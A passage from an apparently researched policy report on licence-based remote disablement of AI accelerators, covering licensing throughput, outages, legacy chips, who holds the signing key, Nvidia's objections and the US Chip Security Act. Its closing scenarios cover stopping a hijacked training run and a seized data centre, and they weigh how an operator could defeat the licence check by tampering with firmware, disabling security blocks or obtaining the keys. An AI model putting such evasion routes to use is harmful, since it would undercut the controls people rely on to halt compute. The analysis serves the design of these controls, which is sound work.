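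In Petrie's example, a million chips have 1,000 blocks each, and every block needs a new licence twice a day, which requires about 23,000 licences per second. An authority that signed each licence separately could not keep its key offline. It could sign large batches of nonces together, but each block would then need extra circuitry to confirm that its nonce was in the batch.

### Outages and older chips

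If the licensing service failed for longer than the licences lasted, every chip that depended on it would stop at about the same time, including chips in hospitals or power companies. Petrie proposes issuing licences that last for days and preparing other ways to deliver them, such as carrying them to the site on a storage device. These measures would keep chips running if a cable broke, but the longer licences would also give a hostile operator more time before the chips stopped. A reduced mode like RAND's might keep a few essential services going. A flaw in the blocks could also stop legitimate work, and Petrie would address this with the testing manufacturers already use for other parts of a chip.

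Licensing would not affect older chips unless their owners installed new firmware. Petrie suggests that governments require the update, or that manufacturers make it a condition of the warranty. Exporters could also offer easier access to future chips in return. An owner who planned to defy a shutdown order would still have good reason to refuse the update.

New hardware would take longer. According to Ansari, CNAS expected widespread deployment to take four years after development, or five and a half to eight years in total. Older chips would gradually matter less for the largest training runs. Emberson and Owen, whom Petrie cites, found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. If that continued and every new chip needed a licence, unlicensed chips would provide an eighth of the total after 30 months.

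### Who holds the key

Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because it would let a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, switch off data centres in other countries. Nuclear inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, work with a country's consent and cannot shut down its reactors remotely.

Petrie and colleagues proposed that FlexHEG licences could need approval from all or most of a defined group of governments. Governments afraid of losing their own chips would want a low approval threshold, so that a few rivals could not block their licences, while those afraid of what others might do with chips would want a high one. Countries outside the group would still depend on the group and might build their own chips instead. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study in which overly strict export controls speed up the growth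 of a rival's domestic industry.

Nvidia publicly opposed kill switches in August 2025, days after Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged back doors in its H20 chip. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He pointed to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious weaknesses. He accepted features that let people find or wipe a lost phone, because these are optional software that the owner controls.

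An expiring licence addresses some of these concerns because it gives nobody a way to read the owner's data or run code on the chip, provided the designers have made no mistakes. Petrie acknowledges that sending out about 10 kilobytes of nonces may worry operators of isolated data centres, who would want to be sure the nonces contained no hidden data. Reber's concern about sabotage is harder to address, because anyone who can disable the licensing service can eventually stop the chips.

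His comparison with phones also suggests a less controversial use, in which the owner controls the switch. An AI company could hold the signing key for its own accelerators, so that they would stop working if someone stole them or seized the building. This would not help a government whose dispute was with the company itself.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the US bill closest to passing in this area, concerns smuggling and does not require chips to stop. According to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the version that a House committee approved in March 2026 would make exporters add security mechanisms to the supply chain for AI chips. These could include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers.

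A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a signed challenge and timing the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund say location verification is possible "without kill switches, backdoors, or hardware changes".

The bill's House sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, put similar limits into a version he offered for the annual defence bill in June. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) does not ban kill switches, but it provides that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It also does not direct the department to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or to apply the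 rules to chips inside the United States.

The Senate's defence bill included the Act by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 4 December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had cleared the Act for the final package with minimal changes. Congress had not yet released the final text or passed the package.

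Even if the Act becomes law, it will take time to have an effect. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose writer says she has no legal experience, points out that the March version gives the department a year to introduce the first requirements. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. The June text would require the department to study ways to prevent tampering and estimate the cost of defeating them on a large scale. These estimates would help anyone designing a licence check.

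Industry groups have argued that chip tracking is untested and may not be feasible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that these groups cannot fairly oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence against tracking. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues separately, in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, that location checks could create new weaknesses in the systems that use the chips.

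Nvidia has since moved towards tracking. Eastland reports that the company will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show where their processors are during US government audits. The software may reveal that chips have gone missing, but tracking alone does not stop them from computing. To stop them, the authoriser would have to issue each new licence only after a successful location check. Ansari describes such a proposal, called region locking.

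### The two cases

In Case A, the staff can use short licences because they run both the machines and the licensing server. If each licence lasted ten minutes and the accelerators renewed every minute, all 1,024 would stop nine to ten minutes after the staff ended renewals. The hostile software on the hosts carries the renewal messages, but blocking them would only stop its own job. A signed timer on each server board could do much the same for today's accelerators if it controlled the main power.

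This works only if the intruder has not reached the licensing server. Someone also has to notice the problem, because an automatic server will keep renewing licences for a hijacked run. The operator could link the server to its monitoring, so that renewals stop if nobody answers an alert within a set time. An unanswered false alarm would then stop a legitimate run.

In Case B, the authorities stop issuing licences, and cutting the network cables does not help the operator. With seven-day licences and no stockpile, every accelerator stops within a week. If a state has seized a foreign company's site and the company holds the key, the company can stop issuing licences from abroad.

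The operator would use that week to attack the mechanism. To keep one copy of a model running, they might need only the eight accelerators in one server. If the licence check were in ordinary firmware, they would have to defeat it eight times, which a well-equipped state could probably do. If each chip instead had 10,000 security blocks, they would have to disable most of the 80,000 blocks without damaging the nearby logic, unless they found a flaw that the blocks shared or obtained the signing keys.
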